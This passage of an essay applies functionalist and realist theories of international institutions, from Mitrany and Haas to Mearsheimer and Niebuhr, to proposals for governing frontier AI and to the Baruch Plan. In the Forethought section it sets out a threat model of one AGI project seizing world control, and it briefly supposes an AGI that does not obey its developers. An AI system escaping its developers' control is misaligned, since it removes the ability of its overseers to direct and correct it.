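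Mitrany did not think a federation of fewer states would do better. Some federalists wanted to unite neighbours, but he replied that living next to each other does not give countries common interests. He also feared that a united continent could be more self-sufficient, and more hostile to outsiders, than any single country in it. Others wanted to unite countries with the same political system, as the American journalist Clarence Streit proposed for democracies. Mitrany thought this assumed far more agreement about democracy than existed. It would also leave the union exposed whenever a member changed its constitution, and events in Europe in the 1930s had shown that democratic constitutions do not keep dictators out.

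Barbara Wootton, a British economist who shared much of Mitrany's diagnosis, wanted a federal agency to direct economic planning worldwide. Mitrany found this impractical and undesirable, and thought governments would more easily accept separate bodies with limited jobs. Wootton had a point, though, because somebody has to decide what happens when the shipping agency's plans conflict with the railway agency's. Mitrany expected agencies to coordinate as the need arose, which is plausible for timetables but less so when one agency's success means another country loses its industry. He was impatient with this sort of dispute, and in *The Functional Approach to World Organization* (Mitrany, 1948) he complained that reformers would sooner fight over a theory than work together on a problem.

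### How Haas changed the theory

Mitrany explained why an agency should have the power its job needs. He had less to say about why governments that had handed over one job would then hand over another. Haas (1958), in *The Uniting of Europe*, looked for the answer in the politics of the European Coal and Steel Community. Mitrany hoped to keep politics out of the agencies, but Haas thought political conflict over an agency's work would make the agency grow. His fullest statement of the theory, *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), is about the International Labour Organization, so he did not mean it for Europe alone.

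Haas wrote of the Community's "power to redirect the loyalties and expectations of political actors". By political actors he mostly meant organised groups, such as parties, trade unions, business associations and officials. His argument did not require them to be idealists. A steel company would take an interest in a new authority because the authority's decisions affected its profits, and after some years of lobbying it would expect important questions to go there. Looking back in 2004, Haas described people who pursue their interests by whatever means the democratic order offers and, if those fail, reconsider what they want and try other means.

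Later scholars distinguish three kinds of spillover, Haas's term for the spread of integration from one sector to another. Functional spillover happens because sectors depend on each other, so a common policy for one works badly until its neighbour has one too. Political spillover happens when organised groups decide they can get more from the new central institution and press their governments to strengthen it. Cultivated spillover comes from the institution's own officials, who look for packages that give every government some gain and the institution more to do.

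Niemann and Schmitter (2009) complain that writers have used "spillover" for several different phenomena, and that critics have often attacked a narrow version of Haas's theory. Rosamond, in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, treats the theory as dynamic and objects to the easy, static reading that one step leads automatically to the next. Haas himself later gave up part of the theory, and historians still argue about how well it fits Europe.

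An invented case shows how much has to go right. Suppose five neighbouring countries set up a common Authority for drones that deliver parcels.

| Step | If it works | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A real power at the start | The Authority certifies drones, and all five governments accept its certificates. | The governments make the certificates advisory, and companies go on applying to each country. |
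| Functional spillover | Drones still have to land at every border, because each country controls them on different radio frequencies. Officials conclude that the Authority should set common ones. | The governments settle frequencies in a one-off treaty, or decide to put up with the landings. |
| Political spillover | Delivery companies and unions form five-country associations, open offices near the Authority and lobby for the change. | Companies that dominate their home markets lobby their own governments to keep the borders closed. |
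| Cultivated spillover | The Authority's staff draft a package that pairs common frequencies with money for remote airfields, so that a country with few drones also gains. | The staff have no right to propose anything, or the governments have chosen a director who avoids quarrels. |
| A binding decision | The governments let a majority of the five set frequencies for all. | One country's army uses some of the frequencies, and its defence ministry insists on a veto. |
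| A shift of loyalty | A company that loses a dispute accepts the ruling and lobbies the Authority to change the rule. | The company asks its own government to defy the ruling, and the government does. |

If each of the six steps had an 80 per cent chance of working, and the steps were independent, all six would work about 26 per cent of the time. They are probably not independent, because the binding decision is more likely once companies have moved their lobbyists, and a defence ministry that objects once will object again.

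The chain can also fail while appearing to succeed. The Authority might go on to issue guidance about frequencies, noise and insurance while every government remained free to ignore it. Philippe Schmitter, a student of Haas, called this growth in scope without a higher level of authority "spill-around". An AI body could likewise add committees and publications every year without gaining the power to stop a training run.

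### Are technical tasks political?

The oldest objection to functionalism is that its technical tasks are political. In 1933 Mitrany wrote that planners had found it "fairly easy to separate the political from the technical aspect" of their work. But specialists who allocate wartime shipping can calculate how much grain fits on the available ships without settling which country should go short. Similarly, engineers can measure the computation used in a training run, but choosing the threshold above which a company must submit to inspection means choosing which companies, from which countries, carry the burden.

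Theiler (2022), in *International functionalism and democracy*, agrees that Mitrany was naive to believe that experts could identify and rank needs without controversy. Mitrany also made no provision for voting inside his agencies. Critics therefore call the theory undemocratic, and expect the public to see an agency's decisions as the orders of unelected experts. Theiler defends the theory by treating the belief in uncontroversial expertise as Mitrany's own addition. The underlying claim is that institutions work best when their form and scope fit their function, so a specialised agency can sometimes meet a need better than a state can. That claim does not require experts to make the decisions. An agency could have an elected assembly and open political conflict and still be functional in Mitrany's sense.

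Some critics doubt that an elected assembly would help, because they think democracy depends on a community whose members feel they belong together. In their view, people who use the same service are not such a community. Theiler draws on several strands of democratic theory to argue in reply that people can become committed to meeting shared needs democratically without a deep common identity. For example, people who draw water from the same river might elect a board to manage it even if they spoke different languages.

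The argument is persuasive for rivers but harder to apply to frontier AI, because if an unsafe system could harm everyone, the relevant public is everyone. An elected assembly for an AI safety agency would be a world assembly for one subject, and its designers would have to weigh India's votes against Norway's, as Clark and Sohn did. Theiler's answer also concerns the legitimacy of a functional agency. Governments might hand over power more slowly to a democratic agency, since it could claim its own mandate against them.

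Critics also doubt that people will shift their loyalty to international agencies. Theiler cites one who thought power could not be transferred to international officials because governments and the public would resist. Mitrany would answer that people everywhere have similar needs and will value whoever meets them. Haas could answer that his theory needs only organised groups to shift their loyalty, for selfish reasons, and that a quarrel over an agency shows that people care what it decides. Niemann and Schmitter report that scholars still disagree about how far loyalties shifted in Europe and about whether spillover needs an issue to stay out of politics or to enter it. Haas's version is more believable but fragile, because a company that backs an agency for profit will back its own government when that pays better.

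### Standards, norms and certificates for AI

Turobov, Coyle and Harding, in *Moving beyond competition*, come closest to Mitrany's original idea. They propose that countries cooperate on AI first in agriculture, education, health, environmental monitoring and cybersecurity, where they see clear benefits and limited security concerns, and then extend what works to harder areas. They base this on 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, about half of them from the OECD, in which they found that the organisations' approaches complement one another. But documents written by officials in these organisations are weak evidence of what rival governments will do.

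The argument for starting with narrow technical tasks is that success in easy fields would build confidence for difficult ones. This argument lacks Haas's functional link, in which the first task cannot succeed without the second. Two countries can spend decades sharing an AI system that spots crop disease without needing a common rule on training runs. Cybersecurity is the most likely exception. Defenders need to know what the newest models can do to their networks, so countries that cooperate on cyber defence might come to want early access to each other's frontier models.

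Ho and colleagues divide the work among four bodies in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what scientists agree on, though it would have little research to draw on and governments might try to politicise it. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly check compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies, would give poorer countries access to advanced systems. An AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers and give them computing power and models to study. It would depend on companies for access to those models, and might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they are most useful.

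Ho and colleagues mention two ways to reach stronger rules, though they do not present the four as stages of a plan. States might join a regime to share in AI's benefits, an idea Ho and colleagues call speculative. The regime might also control inputs such as chips. They expect the need for such controls to grow as cheaper training puts dangerous systems within reach of more people, the same trend that makes Scher and colleagues want to restrict research into better training methods. The countries that most need access to frontier AI are mostly not the ones building it, so an offer of access might bring Kenya into the regime but would not bind the United States.

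The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divides the work further. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions, none of which has authority over the others. Carnegie expects one to emerge for AI, with different members for science, standards, access and security. It recommends this partly because treaties take so long to negotiate. Governments could begin with non-binding declarations, international organisations could gradually work the norms in those declarations into their activities, and some of the norms might eventually become binding law.

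That last step is Carnegie's mechanism, and it depends on governments choosing to take it. A norm can spread widely without becoming binding, as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics did when all 193 member states adopted it in 2021. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 but had not adopted the recommendation when Carnegie was writing. Carnegie also warns that a government which dislikes one institution can turn to another or start a rival. If spillover needs a single centre where companies and officials gather, a regime complex may hinder it because it has several.

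The certification scheme that Trager and others proposed in 2023 has a stronger mechanism, because certified countries would restrict trade with uncertified ones. A small exporting country would have to choose between meeting safety standards it had no part in writing and losing its customers. Haas's political spillover could follow, since companies that pay to comply with the rules have a reason to demand that foreign competitors comply too. The threat is weaker against larger economies, since few countries could manage without American software.

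### Chips as the lever

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the most complete sequence, which begins inside individual countries. A company would first notify its government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment before each run, and later need approval. The government would eventually audit data centres too. One technique is to send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time might be busy with a secret training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was doing.

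Belfield describes a plan in which national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models, would compare methods and run joint evaluations. Their network would grow into an International AI Agency, which would develop common safeguards, monitor whether countries applied them and eventually trial inspections. A Secure Chips Agreement would support the Agency by letting only countries with certified regulation import the most advanced chips. It would start with a register that gave each chip a unique number, then add random audits and features built into the hardware. Belfield also describes a joint project, led by the United States with its allies, that would take over frontier training runs and eventually seek agreements with adversaries.

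At every stage, the reward for joining is access to chips, which works because so few companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three suppliers, while the nuclear goods that exporting countries control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. He also expects the early structures to create pressure "for closing loopholes, harmonising standards and preventing free-riding". This restates Haas's argument. A government that audits its own data centres will soon notice that its companies can rent computers abroad, and will want foreign governments to audit their data centres too.

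The sequence seems weak in two ways. It assumes that progress in AI will continue to depend on very large amounts of computation, and Belfield says the scenarios would be much less attractive if that stopped being true. It would also force countries that buy chips to accept rules that the countries controlling the supply could change. The United States could deny chips to an uncertified importer, but nobody could easily do the same to the United States. China would be vulnerable to this only until it could make enough advanced chips of its own. For importing states the result might feel like level 5, while for the leading supplier it would be closer to level 3 unless it chose to bind itself.

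Early measures can also be reversed. Belfield wrote that governments had already taken the first steps, and among them he counted an executive order by President Biden that used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Spillover requires the first institution to last long enough for companies and officials to organise their work around it.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a group with a Chinese and a Cambridge co-lead, also calls for widely accepted standards as early as possible. It would put the UN at the centre, and it treats export controls and technological blockades as an obstacle to cooperation. Belfield's plan therefore depends on chip restrictions that some people in China object to, even though it would eventually have to win over their government. Gradual plans can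 postpone the question of who controls the central institution, but they can't avoid it.

The heads of the leading AI companies want international oversight, and three of OpenAI's founders proposed an IAEA for superintelligence in 2023. This seems to favour Haas, but he expected companies to support an authority whose decisions already affected their profits. A company gives up very little by supporting an authority that does not exist, and its lobbyists can oppose domestic rules at the same time.

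### Building AI together

Some proposals begin with a joint project instead of rules. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that fear dependence on foreign AI, could build competitive frontier models by pooling computers, researchers and data. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The bridge powers could draw on more than €20 billion of planned European computing centres. The Forum also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That count would include a French researcher employed in California, so fewer than 87 may work outside the two countries.

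The project could gain binding power only through shared ownership. Countries that had paid for a model together would need to decide together when it was safe to release, and might accept majority votes on that. This would be level 5 for one project and its members. A successful project might also give the group bargaining power with Washington and Beijing. But the declared purpose is to preserve each member's sovereignty, and governments that join for that reason are unlikely to want the project to become their regulator.

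"CERN for AI" is a looser version of the same idea. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, found 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that used the label. Some are meant to provide a public alternative to the commercial laboratories, some a centre for testing models, and some a secure supply of computing power for Europe. Few people propose the version that would do most to limit dangerous development, in which the leading companies pause and merge their work into a single laboratory.

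Critics argue that a new public laboratory competing with the companies would probably stay two or three generations behind them and would add another developer to the race. A laboratory devoted to safety research would be useful if the world lacked research, but the critics think it lacks enforcement. They also argue that merging the companies would be harder than founding an institution, since even the smaller ones would resist, and that working on a laboratory would leave officials less time for rules. They want governments to agree now on red lines, meaning things that no AI developer may do, and then create an inspectorate like the IAEA to verify them. This reverses Mitrany's order by putting the political commitment before the technical details.

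The critics are right that a laboratory has no built-in route to binding power. Spillover would require the laboratory's work to depend on outsiders obeying rules, and merely building good models does not. Testing other people's models might, because the laboratory would need companies to hand them over, and governments that relied on its results could make testing compulsory. It would also employ specialists from many countries who had agreed on how to measure danger, and inspectors would need those measurements to tell whether anyone had crossed a red line.

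## The case against institutional blueprints

Mitrany and Haas disliked complete designs because they thought authority had to grow out of useful work, but both still expected it to grow. Other critics doubt that any institution, however it begins, can hold strong states to a rule they no longer want. Some say a world government would need a world community, which does not exist. Others fear what a world authority would do if it succeeded. Answering one of these objections often makes another worse. An army, for instance, would help a world authority bind the United States but would also make that authority more dangerous to everyone else.

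### Power and the institutions built on it

E. H. Carr worked in the British Foreign Office for most of twenty years before becoming a professor of international politics at Aberystwyth in 1936. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), he tried to explain why the League of Nations had done so little to prevent another war. He thought its designers had started from their wish to abolish war and drawn up an institution that would do so if governments behaved as they hoped. Carr liked the story that Woodrow Wilson, asked whether the League would work, replied that if it wouldn't, it must be made to work.

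Carr's more damaging argument was against the claim that peace is in everyone's interest. Britain and France had won in 1918 and wanted to keep the settlement, while Germany wanted to overturn it. The winners gave up nothing by accepting a rule against changing borders by force, and they called it a universal principle. Carr regarded such principles as "the unconscious reflections of national policy". He wrote that plans for a more perfect League were "elegant superstructures" that would have to wait until somebody had dug the foundations.

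A reader of the AI proposals could ask, in Carr's spirit, whose position each one protects. Belfield sees chip restrictions as leverage for a safety regime, while the World Internet Conference's group treats export controls as an obstacle to cooperation. It is harder to say whose position a worldwide halt would protect, because it would preserve the leader's advantage but also require the leader to give up the most. Motive alone can't show whether a rule is good, since a rule that suits the strong may also prevent a disaster. Carr's own respect for power misled him badly. The first edition of his book praised the Munich agreement of 1938, which handed part of Czechoslovakia to Germany, as close to a model of peaceful change. He cut the passage from the 1946 edition.

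Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) turned this suspicion into a deductive argument. He assumes that no authority stands above states, that every state has some means of hurting the others, that no state can be certain what the others intend, that states want above all to survive, and that they think strategically about how to do so. He argues that none of these assumptions alone leads to conflict, but that together they make states fear one another, rely on themselves and seek as much power as they can get relative to their rivals.

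States in this world still cooperate, but they worry about cheating and about who gains more. Suppose sharing safety techniques would add 10 units of value to American AI and 15 to Chinese AI. An American government that cared only about its own gain would accept the deal, but one that cared about the gap would refuse because China would gain more. Mearsheimer concludes that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power, because the strongest states create them and shape their rules. In his account, NATO helped keep the peace in Cold War Europe only as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat.

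He argued against the belief that institutions prevent war, and by institutions he meant rules that states choose to obey. His argument doesn't show that a true world government would fail, because one would remove the anarchy the argument assumes, but it does imply that states would never set one up. Clark and Sohn's disarmament plan illustrates why. Its yearly proportional cuts would leave the balance between two rivals unchanged on paper, but the advantage from cheating would grow every year. Fifty hidden warheads would matter little against a rival with five thousand but could decide a war against a rival with none. A hidden data centre would likewise become more valuable under a strict cap on AI.

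Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, accept much of this argument. They agree that states are self-interested, that nobody can enforce agreements from above, and that governments cooperate only when they have substantial interests in common, but they reject the conclusion that institutions make almost no difference. In 1990 Mearsheimer had forecast that NATO might disintegrate without a Soviet threat and that the European Community would probably grow weaker. Five years later both were expanding. Keohane and Martin also ask why major governments would invest so much money and reputation in institutions that don't matter. Mearsheimer's answer was that American policymakers find realism uncongenial, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which states calculate carefully. Ruggie (1995) points out that American officials after 1945 had institutional aims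 for the UN, NATO and European unification, and pursued them against realist opposition.

NATO has grown to 32 members, and its survival is evidence that an institution can outlast the threat that produced it. But NATO decides by consensus, so its survival is little evidence about whether an institution can overrule the United States.

For AI, the most important part of this exchange concerns when states care who gains more. Keohane and Martin cite Duncan Snidal's finding that this concern has little effect on cooperation when the total benefits are large or when more than two states are involved. It matters more when military technology favours the attacker. Frontier AI has two leading states, and a large enough lead might let one disarm the other, so by these tests AI is one of the harder cases for cooperation. Cooperation may still be possible, because Keohane and Martin rule out a role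 for institutions only where two states have perfectly opposed interests, and Washington and Beijing would both lose if an AI system escaped everyone's control. They also think institutions help by supplying information. A government that can't see into a rival's laboratories has to plan for the worst, and an inspectorate could give it evidence that this is unnecessary.

In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), Mearsheimer still calls great-power competition endemic to the modern system of states. According to a summary in India's World, he expects China, Russia and the United States to remain the three great powers for fifty years, and he regards Russia's alignment with China as an anomaly because Russia has strong reasons to help balance against China. If his theory is wrong about the main alignment among the three, it is a weak guide to which of them would join an AI agreement.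 Karkour (2026), in *Public intellectual and the prison of theory*, adds that Mearsheimer derives strict limits on what states can do but offers policymakers little help in dealing with the consequences.

### Government and community

The American Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr criticized both idealists and realists. In a 1942 essay, republished in the magazine Providence (2017), he complained that idealists either ignored power or imagined a central pool of it without asking which "tributaries" would fill the pool. He thought realists were too cynical, because a reputation for taking moral aims seriously is itself a source of power.

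The atomic bomb made world government a popular cause. Fagley (1946), in *World Government vs. World Community*, recalled that the peace movement had united behind the UN Charter, which the US Senate approved by 89 votes to 2. Then the bomb revived the old quarrel between those who wanted to build on the UN and those who wanted to replace it. Fagley objected that a world monopoly of power needed a community of shared values behind it. Niebuhr made a similar case that year in an essay that Lovin discusses in *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*. Niebuhr wrote that every human community had a long history of cohesion before anyone consciously set about changing it. He also noticed that much of the enthusiasm for world government was anti-Russian.

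Niebuhr made this case most fully in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949), where he reduced the fallacy of world government to two points. Nobody can create a government by decree, except by tyranny, and a government can do only a limited amount to hold a community together. Police can deal with a few lawbreakers but not with half a population that rejects the law, and most people obey because the laws roughly match their idea of justice. He thought admirers of the American Constitution forgot that the thirteen states had fought a war together before they wrote it. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which takes the 1787 convention as its model, has to answer this objection.

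Niebuhr also argued that people have often united against a common enemy, but never simply because they feared each other. Scher and colleagues are counting on fear of superintelligence to bring the United States and China together. Niebuhr's argument applies if each government mainly fears the other's AI, but if both come to fear AI itself, AI may come to resemble a common enemy.

A possible reply is that institutions help create the feelings they need. In *World Law and World Reform*, the philosopher Susanne Langer observed that people attach their moral feelings to political institutions, the steadiest symbols of their values. Since those institutions are still national, "our interests are global, our consciences are tribal". On this view, it is a mistake to wait for a world community before building world institutions. Italy is some evidence for this. Only a small minority of its people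 spoke Italian when it became one kingdom in 1861, and schools, conscription and a common government did much to make them a nation. But unification also depended heavily on the Piedmontese army, so Italy fits Niebuhr's exception for imposed governments.

His objection is also weaker against a narrow body than against a full government. IMF amendments bind even members that voted against them, and this works without a world community. An agency that counted chips could probably work the same way, but one that could close a country's most valuable industry would need people in that country to accept the closure order as fair.

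### Piecemeal reform and the missing agent

The philosopher Karl Popper made the case against large designs in general in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Someone who rebuilds a whole society at once, he argued, can't learn from the results, because too many things change together to tell which measure caused which effect. The rebuilding also hurts many people, and its planners learn to treat every complaint as obstruction, so they stop hearing about their real mistakes. It takes so long that the next generation may not want what the first one planned. Popper preferred reformers to find and attack the most urgent evils one at a time.

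Popper accepted blueprints for single institutions, such as health insurance or arbitration courts, because a mistake in one does limited damage and is fairly easy to correct. Falk's "central guidance" for the whole world clearly fails this test. Scher and colleagues' treaty deals with one urgent danger, as Popper recommended, but a mistake in it would do serious harm, and the treaty would make leaving very hard. Unnecessary limits would also be hard to detect, because the harm would consist largely of medicines and discoveries that were never made. Scher and colleagues can answer that Popper's method assumes a society survives its errors and can learn from them, and that a society may not survive its first serious mistake with superintelligence.

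Hedley Bull, an Australian who taught international relations at Oxford, examined the World Order Models Project's ideas in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He argued that states already form a kind of society, with shared rules and practices such as diplomacy, international law and the balance of power. He thought war, injustice and environmental damage had deeper causes than the division of the world into states. If governments can't agree on how to divide the cost of cleaner air, moving the argument to a world assembly won't produce agreement. Falk's plan assumed a consensus that, if it existed, would let existing states solve much of the problem themselves. *Bull's Political Vision* (2017) credits him with seeing that great powers can both sustain and undermine world order. An essay at E-International Relations is more critical, treating his chapters on alternative paths to world order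 as reviews of work now mostly forgotten, though that neglect also reflects on the alternatives themselves.

The weakest part of the project was its account of who would bring the new order about. Kelley and Wekkin, in *The Disorder of World Thought*, call its ideas about transition an "eclectic potpourri", and the answers they collect do vary a good deal:

| Writer | Who would bring the change about |
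| --- | --- |
| Kothari | Governments and national elites of poorer countries, by pooling resources and unsettling the existing distribution of power |
| Galtung | A citizens' movement that eventually fills ministries and corporations with a million people like Daniel Ellsberg, the American analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers |
| Washburn and Wehr | Universities, through courses and academic work on world order |
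| Falk | Progressive governments such as Sweden, Canada and Norway, progressive cities, and social movements |

Falk also assumed, in Kelley and Wekkin's account, that the capabilities of states would shrink by half between the 1970s and 2000 while regional and functional bodies grew. Instead, UN membership grew from 127 in 1970 to 189 in 2000 as former colonies and Soviet republics became independent states.

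Stanley Michalak challenged Falk on this in The Review of Politics (1980). He thought their differences were largely empirical, because Falk saw new political forces rising that could carry out the change, while Michalak doubted that they existed in any strength or would grow. Falk's reply, *The Shaping of World Order Studies* (1980), cited the high rate of abstention in American elections and the founding of the Citizens' Party in 1979 as signs of a loss of faith in mainstream politics. The party's presidential candidate won about 0.3 per cent of the vote in 1980. The mobilisation Falk expected in the 1980s did happen, mainly against nuclear weapons, but the Cold War ended without anything like central guidance.

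In *The World Order Models Project and its Critics* (1978), Falk had already said that he had significantly modified his prediction that other political forms were rapidly replacing the state. One critic, Tom Farer, wanted a carefully worked-out picture of what was possible. Falk answered that nobody can know the political future in that detail, and that critics demanded it only of people who wanted change, though officials in the White House and the Kremlin could not provide it either. This is fair up to a point, but someone proposing a new order needs a theory of transition, which officials don't need to keep things as they are.

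The AI blueprints are more specific about who would act, since Scher and colleagues expect the American and Chinese governments to carry out their plan. Those governments would also have to give up the most.

Designers can fairly reply that a stated goal still helps people judge the early steps. Keohane and Martin give another reason to have one, though they weren't defending blueprints. Two rivals may both prefer any of several agreements to none, yet fail to settle on one because the agreements favour different sides. An institution can help by making one agreement prominent enough for both to choose. A published treaty text might do the same in a crisis.

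Carr also supports the sceptics less than his reputation suggests. He thought consistent realism lacked a goal, an emotional appeal, a right of moral judgement and a reason to act. In a passage reprinted in The National Interest's *E.H. Carr*, he says that after demolishing the current utopia "we still need to build a new utopia of our own", which will fall to realist criticism in turn. He followed his own advice in *Conditions of Peace* (1942), where he proposed a European Planning Authority to reorganise the continent's economy. His argument supports having a goal, but it gives much weaker support for fixing voting weights and troop numbers years before any government has agreed to negotiate.

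### An authority nobody could remove

Immanuel Kant, who wanted a league of nations, argued in 1795 that separate states were better than one power ruling them all, which he thought would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. Bull added that people persecuted by a world government would have no other country to flee to. Even Saul Mendlovitz, who started the World Order Models Project, feared world government. Readers took him for a dreamer because he predicted some form of it by 2000, but Falk explains that Mendlovitz thought it would most probably be a totalitarian extension of the state system.

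Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a world government might arise without a founding treaty. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If developers learn to make AGI do what they intend, the first project to build it must choose whose instructions it ultimately obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If AGI then improves AI research so quickly that superintelligence soon follows, the board would control something no rival could match. It might automate nearly all of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The board would then decide what happened next, including whether to give any of that power back.

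The argument holds only if progress is very fast, lasts a long time and depends little on outsiders. Forethought says that nobody knows whether progress will meet these conditions, and that its own conclusions are weakly held.

The value of a lead in AI depends on how much AGI speeds up research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States is six months ahead. If its research sped up tenfold when it built AGI, it would make roughly five years' worth of progress at the old rate before its rival built AGI too. If its research only doubled in speed, it would make roughly one year's worth. The leader would also have to turn its software advantage into a physical one. Factories, drones and power stations take time to build, and rivals can see large data centres and bomb them. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but it could not dictate to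 the Soviet Union. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because an AI able to do everything Forethought lists would be far more versatile than a few dozen bombs.

Other countries could also threaten war or cut off parts of the chip supply chain unless they got access to the model. If the developer is a private company, its own government can monitor it and take it over. So it seems possible, but far from the default, that one project would decide for the world. If AGI doesn't obey its developers, the project's board wouldn't be in charge either, which would be worse.

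Forethought nevertheless thinks the possibility should influence how governments set up an AGI project. A project led by governments would be better than one led by a company, because company boards are not designed to govern political power and a chief executive might outmanoeuvre the board. Several governments would be better than one, since the others could resist if one became authoritarian. Each country should have a fixed share of the votes, because one vote per person would reward whichever country increased its population fastest, possibly with digital citizens. The arrangement should also be interim, as it first was for the satellite consortium Intelsat, so that members could design a permanent one later with AI's help.

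The most contentious recommendation is that a coalition of democracies should run the project and exclude other countries. Forethought's reasons are partly practical, since the United States would be unlikely to accept a global vote. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, against 31 per cent in the countries most likely to take part. It also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. That last argument depends on valuing each tenfold increase equally, which people in the excluded countries would probably dispute. The figure of "hundreds of millions" also seems to leave out India, the largest democracy.

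Forethought also reasons that a multilateral project is less likely to become an autocracy but more likely to end up ruling the world, because it would start with more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer rivals outside. Forethought wants to offer those outsiders major benefits and credible assurances that their sovereignty will be respected. Mearsheimer would doubt that such assurances could be credible, since intentions can change and a superintelligent coalition would have no equal to restrain it. The interim arrangement has the same weakness. Intelsat's members could insist on renegotiating because none of them had the power to ignore the others, but a government that held most of the keys to a superintelligence might refuse to renegotiate.

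### What sceptics expect for AI

People who accept much of this case expect governments to handle AI through great-power bargains, deterrence or a dominant coalition, and expect little from universal bodies. Few of them are strict realists like Mearsheimer.

In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil argues against a universal body for AI. He argues that a single global agency would be too broad, because autonomous weapons, surveillance and economic development need different rules, and that governments don't agree on what the long-term dangers are. He points to the UN's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, which was non-binding and fairly simple. Five countries, including India and Russia, still voted against it, and eight, including China, abstained. Nabil proposes that existing UN agencies work on AI in their own fields, develop voluntary frameworks and advise poorer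 countries. This resembles Mitrany's approach without the binding power, and it would leave the strongest states as free as they are now.

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison urged the American and Chinese leaders to start talking to each other about AI's dangers, as the superpowers had about nuclear weapons. They wanted to start with the great powers and treated a wider international order for AI as a later step. Scher and colleagues are not sceptics, but their Executive Council of two members with vetoes is also a great-power bargain.

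*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, mainly proposes deterrence. They expect states to hold back from bids for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage such projects, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking data centres. But a dangerous training run, unlike a missile launch, may be hard to tell from an ordinary one, so a government could misread its rival and attack for no reason or wait too long.

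Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, preferred a dominant coalition of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Its members would secure the chip supply chain, deny adversaries advanced chips and use their lead for military superiority, while offering other countries a share of the benefits in return for support. Forethought's coalition is similar but more formal. Both coalitions would have to hold together while their members competed commercially, and both would give China a reason to race.

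The sceptical options still need some institutions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to agree on what would provoke sabotage and to use inspections, so that nobody attacks by mistake. A coalition needs rules for sharing chips and models among its members. None of this requires more than level 4 of the six-level scale.

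## Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium, run the plants that could make bomb material and ensure that anyone who broke its rules was punished. The plan was level 6 on the six-level scale and is the closest precedent for what the AI blueprints would require of the leading powers. The Soviet Union would not accept it, and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

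Supporters of blueprints can argue that the design was sound until Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it, added demands that Moscow was bound to reject. If so, Soviet negotiators should have objected mainly to those demands. Functionalists can argue that the Americans should have started with a smaller shared task instead of asking for a complete authority before the two countries had run anything together. That explanation works only if such a task was available. Sceptics think the terms hardly mattered, because neither government would do without the bomb while it feared the other. If so, both should have kept working on bombs whatever the terms.

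### From inspection to ownership

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr suggested international control before the bomb existed. In 1944 he urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating, but his appeal mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

Serious planning began only after Hiroshima. In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in Moscow to set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Soviet Union accepted the American demand that control come in stages, and in return the Western governments agreed that the Commission would answer to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Stages and the veto later became two of the main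 points on which the talks broke down.

To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which gave most of the work to five consultants. They included their chairman, David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, the agency Mitrany admired, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. The resulting report is known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

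Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first tried to make inspection work, and gave up. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, they explained that uranium for electricity and uranium for bombs go through much the same mines, refineries and plants until a late stage. If a treaty banned only the bomb, each country could lawfully own most of what it needed to make one, and inspectors would have to work out what the owners intended. By one estimate, guarding against diversion at a single uranium-separation plant would take 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also have to question people of every rank and track where scientists worked, probably including students. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone.

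The Acheson-Lilienthal Report doubted that able scientists would take jobs as inspectors if the work consisted only of looking for cheating. It argued that an agency that did no research of its own would fall behind, since inspectors cannot look for a device they have never heard of. Each government would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to start a secret programme.

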